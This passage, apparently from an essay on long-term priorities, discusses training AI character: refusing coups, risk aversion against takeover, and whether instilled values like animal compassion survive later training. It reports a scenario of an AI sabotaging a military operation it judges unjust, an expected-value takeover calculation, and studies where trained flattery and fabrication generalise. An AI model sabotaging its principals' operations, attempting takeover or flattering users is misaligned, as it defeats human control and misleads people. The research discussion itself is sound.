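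Someone who can't tell whether our descendants' existence is good could still have reason to think that helping them is good, despite a similar argument to the contrary. In the same way, we can doubt whether life in a city is good overall and still be confident that clean water would improve it. Giving descendants more power is different, because they could use it to spread whatever is bad about their civilisation.

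MacAskill says in the introduction to the Forethought collection that the strongest argument against his programme is doubt about whether anyone can make progress on it. He also notes that many people who worked on preventing astronomical suffering have concluded that they are clueless.

### Training the character of AI systems

A company can train an AI system and test its behaviour before releasing it. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that working out what characters AI systems should have, and getting companies to train them that way, is among the most valuable things people can do today. By character they mean stable dispositions that affect how a system acts in ethically significant situations. If AI systems come to advise leaders, draft laws and run organisations, the few companies that train them will in effect choose the personality of much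 of the world's workforce.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much one decision can matter. Its leaders ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed, whereas AI soldiers trained to follow every order would have stormed the building.

The main objection is that competition will undo whatever a company chooses now, because customers and armies will buy the systems that suit them. MacAskill and Davidson reply that constitutional crises are too rare for the market to determine how AI behaves in them. They add that early systems may shape what the public expects of later ones, so more than one standard could become stable.

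It is less clear which character to aim for in an AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, MacAskill compares a fully obedient AI to a hammer, which can hit a person's head as well as it can hit a nail. He would give AI systems some mild and uncontroversial prosocial drives. But he also takes seriously the argument that a system without goals of its own is safer because it has no bad goals to pursue. One reply is that AI systems learn from text written by people who have goals, so an AI without goals might pick up an arbitrary one. He says it is ultimately an empirical question which type is safer.

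Giving an AI a good character can also backfire. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, an AI with exemplary values sabotages a military operation that it reasonably considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's system that follows any instruction.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes two other ways in which better-aligned AI could do harm. One is the *bad principal* problem, in which the person whose wishes the AI follows wants to misuse it. The other is the *dangerous valley*, in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose releasing a system earns its developer 10 units and benefits nobody else, while a failure would cost the developer 100 units and society as a whole 1,000. If the chance of failure is 20%, the developer expects to lose 10 units and doesn't release the system. If better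 training cuts the chance to 5%, the developer expects to gain 5 units and releases it, but the expected loss to society is 40.

MacAskill also suggests making AI systems averse to risk, so that even one with bad goals would rather make a deal than attempt a takeover. Suppose a system can accept 4 units of resources or take a 10% chance of seizing 100. If it maximises expected resources, it attempts the takeover, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 4. If it values resources by their square root, it takes the deal, because √4 = 2 is more than 0.1 × √100 = 1. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models with 9 to 31 billion parameters could instil risk aversion that carried over to unfamiliar situations. It is not yet known whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to make reliable deals with such systems.

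### Do trained values generalise and last?

In the study most relevant to the donor, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make an AI system care about animals. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents. These linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI with compassion for other creatures, but didn't include any instruction that the model should care about animals. The model then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and fictional species, and another AI system graded its moral reasoning.

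The model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also showed more compassion for humans, although the documents didn't cover them. The comparison isn't clean, because the first model was trained on about 27 times as much text about compassion as the second, but the value did generalise beyond its training.

The advantage disappeared, however, after Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the model 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) similarly found that compassion for animals carried over to every language tested but that later training in helpfulness weakened it. Standard tests of helpfulness and safety didn't detect the loss. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that training a model to follow a set of rules took hold,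 but that later training that rewarded breaking the rules largely overrode it. They also cite studies in which trained values survived further training.

Bad traits generalise too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models in a single domain to flatter users, invent facts or give malicious advice. The same traits appeared when the models answered questions about health, careers and car maintenance, although malice was weaker than the other two. A company that accidentally rewards flattery in one kind of task may therefore get it in others.

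*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies such side effects by training a model on one value, measuring how its adherence to many other values changes, and trying to predict these changes before training. If such predictions become reliable, a company could check beforehand whether, for instance, teaching a system compassion for animals would make it less honest, but the donor can't run a similar check on a whole society.

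This evidence all concerns q<sub>1</sub>, the chance that an intervention changes values in the intended direction. Developers can raise q<sub>1</sub> by retesting a system after each stage of training and correcting any loss of the intended values. But the tests don't show whether those values will survive when AI systems help to train their successors, or when someone deliberately tries to remove them. The tests also leave q<sub>2</sub> unchanged. For example, a system that scores 77% on questions about animals might still help people build Reversomelas.

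### Refusing to help with a coup

A company could train its systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, a narrow trait that does better than compassion on q<sub>2</sub>. Testers can invent thousands of coup plots, see what a system does, and retrain it before release if it goes along with one. Few customers want to stage a coup, so competition puts little pressure on companies to drop the trait. The company also doesn't need to know what people should value, or give the system any ambitions of its own.

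Of the interventions considered here, this one comes closest to having a predictable sign. On Vinding's graded rule, it would probably deserve more support than the campaign for animals. But the case for it depends on the premise that the far future will be better in expectation if power remains shared than if one group seizes it. The main support for that premise is MacAskill's argument that people who seize power are probably worse than average. DiGiovanni would reply that "shared power", like "human space colonisation", is too broad a category to compare with anything.

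The premise also has to hold in a world where many governments are already dictatorships. An AI system that always upholds the law protects whoever makes the law. MacAskill and Davidson want companies to agree in advance on AI characters that the main holders of power can accept, and they note that China's leaders won't want foreign armies to have AI that helps overthrow the Communist Party. Such an agreement could prevent a coup in a democracy, but also an uprising against a dictator. The trait does good overall only if the coups it prevents matter more than the uprisings it prevents.

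Refusing to join a coup could also change the risk of extinction. The change is probably smaller than the one from a treaty that decides who builds advanced AI, but nobody has shown that it is small enough to ignore.

A donor who accepts all this has a fairly good reason to fund work on the trait, but not to return to the campaign for animals, because people who share power can treat hens as badly as a dictator can.
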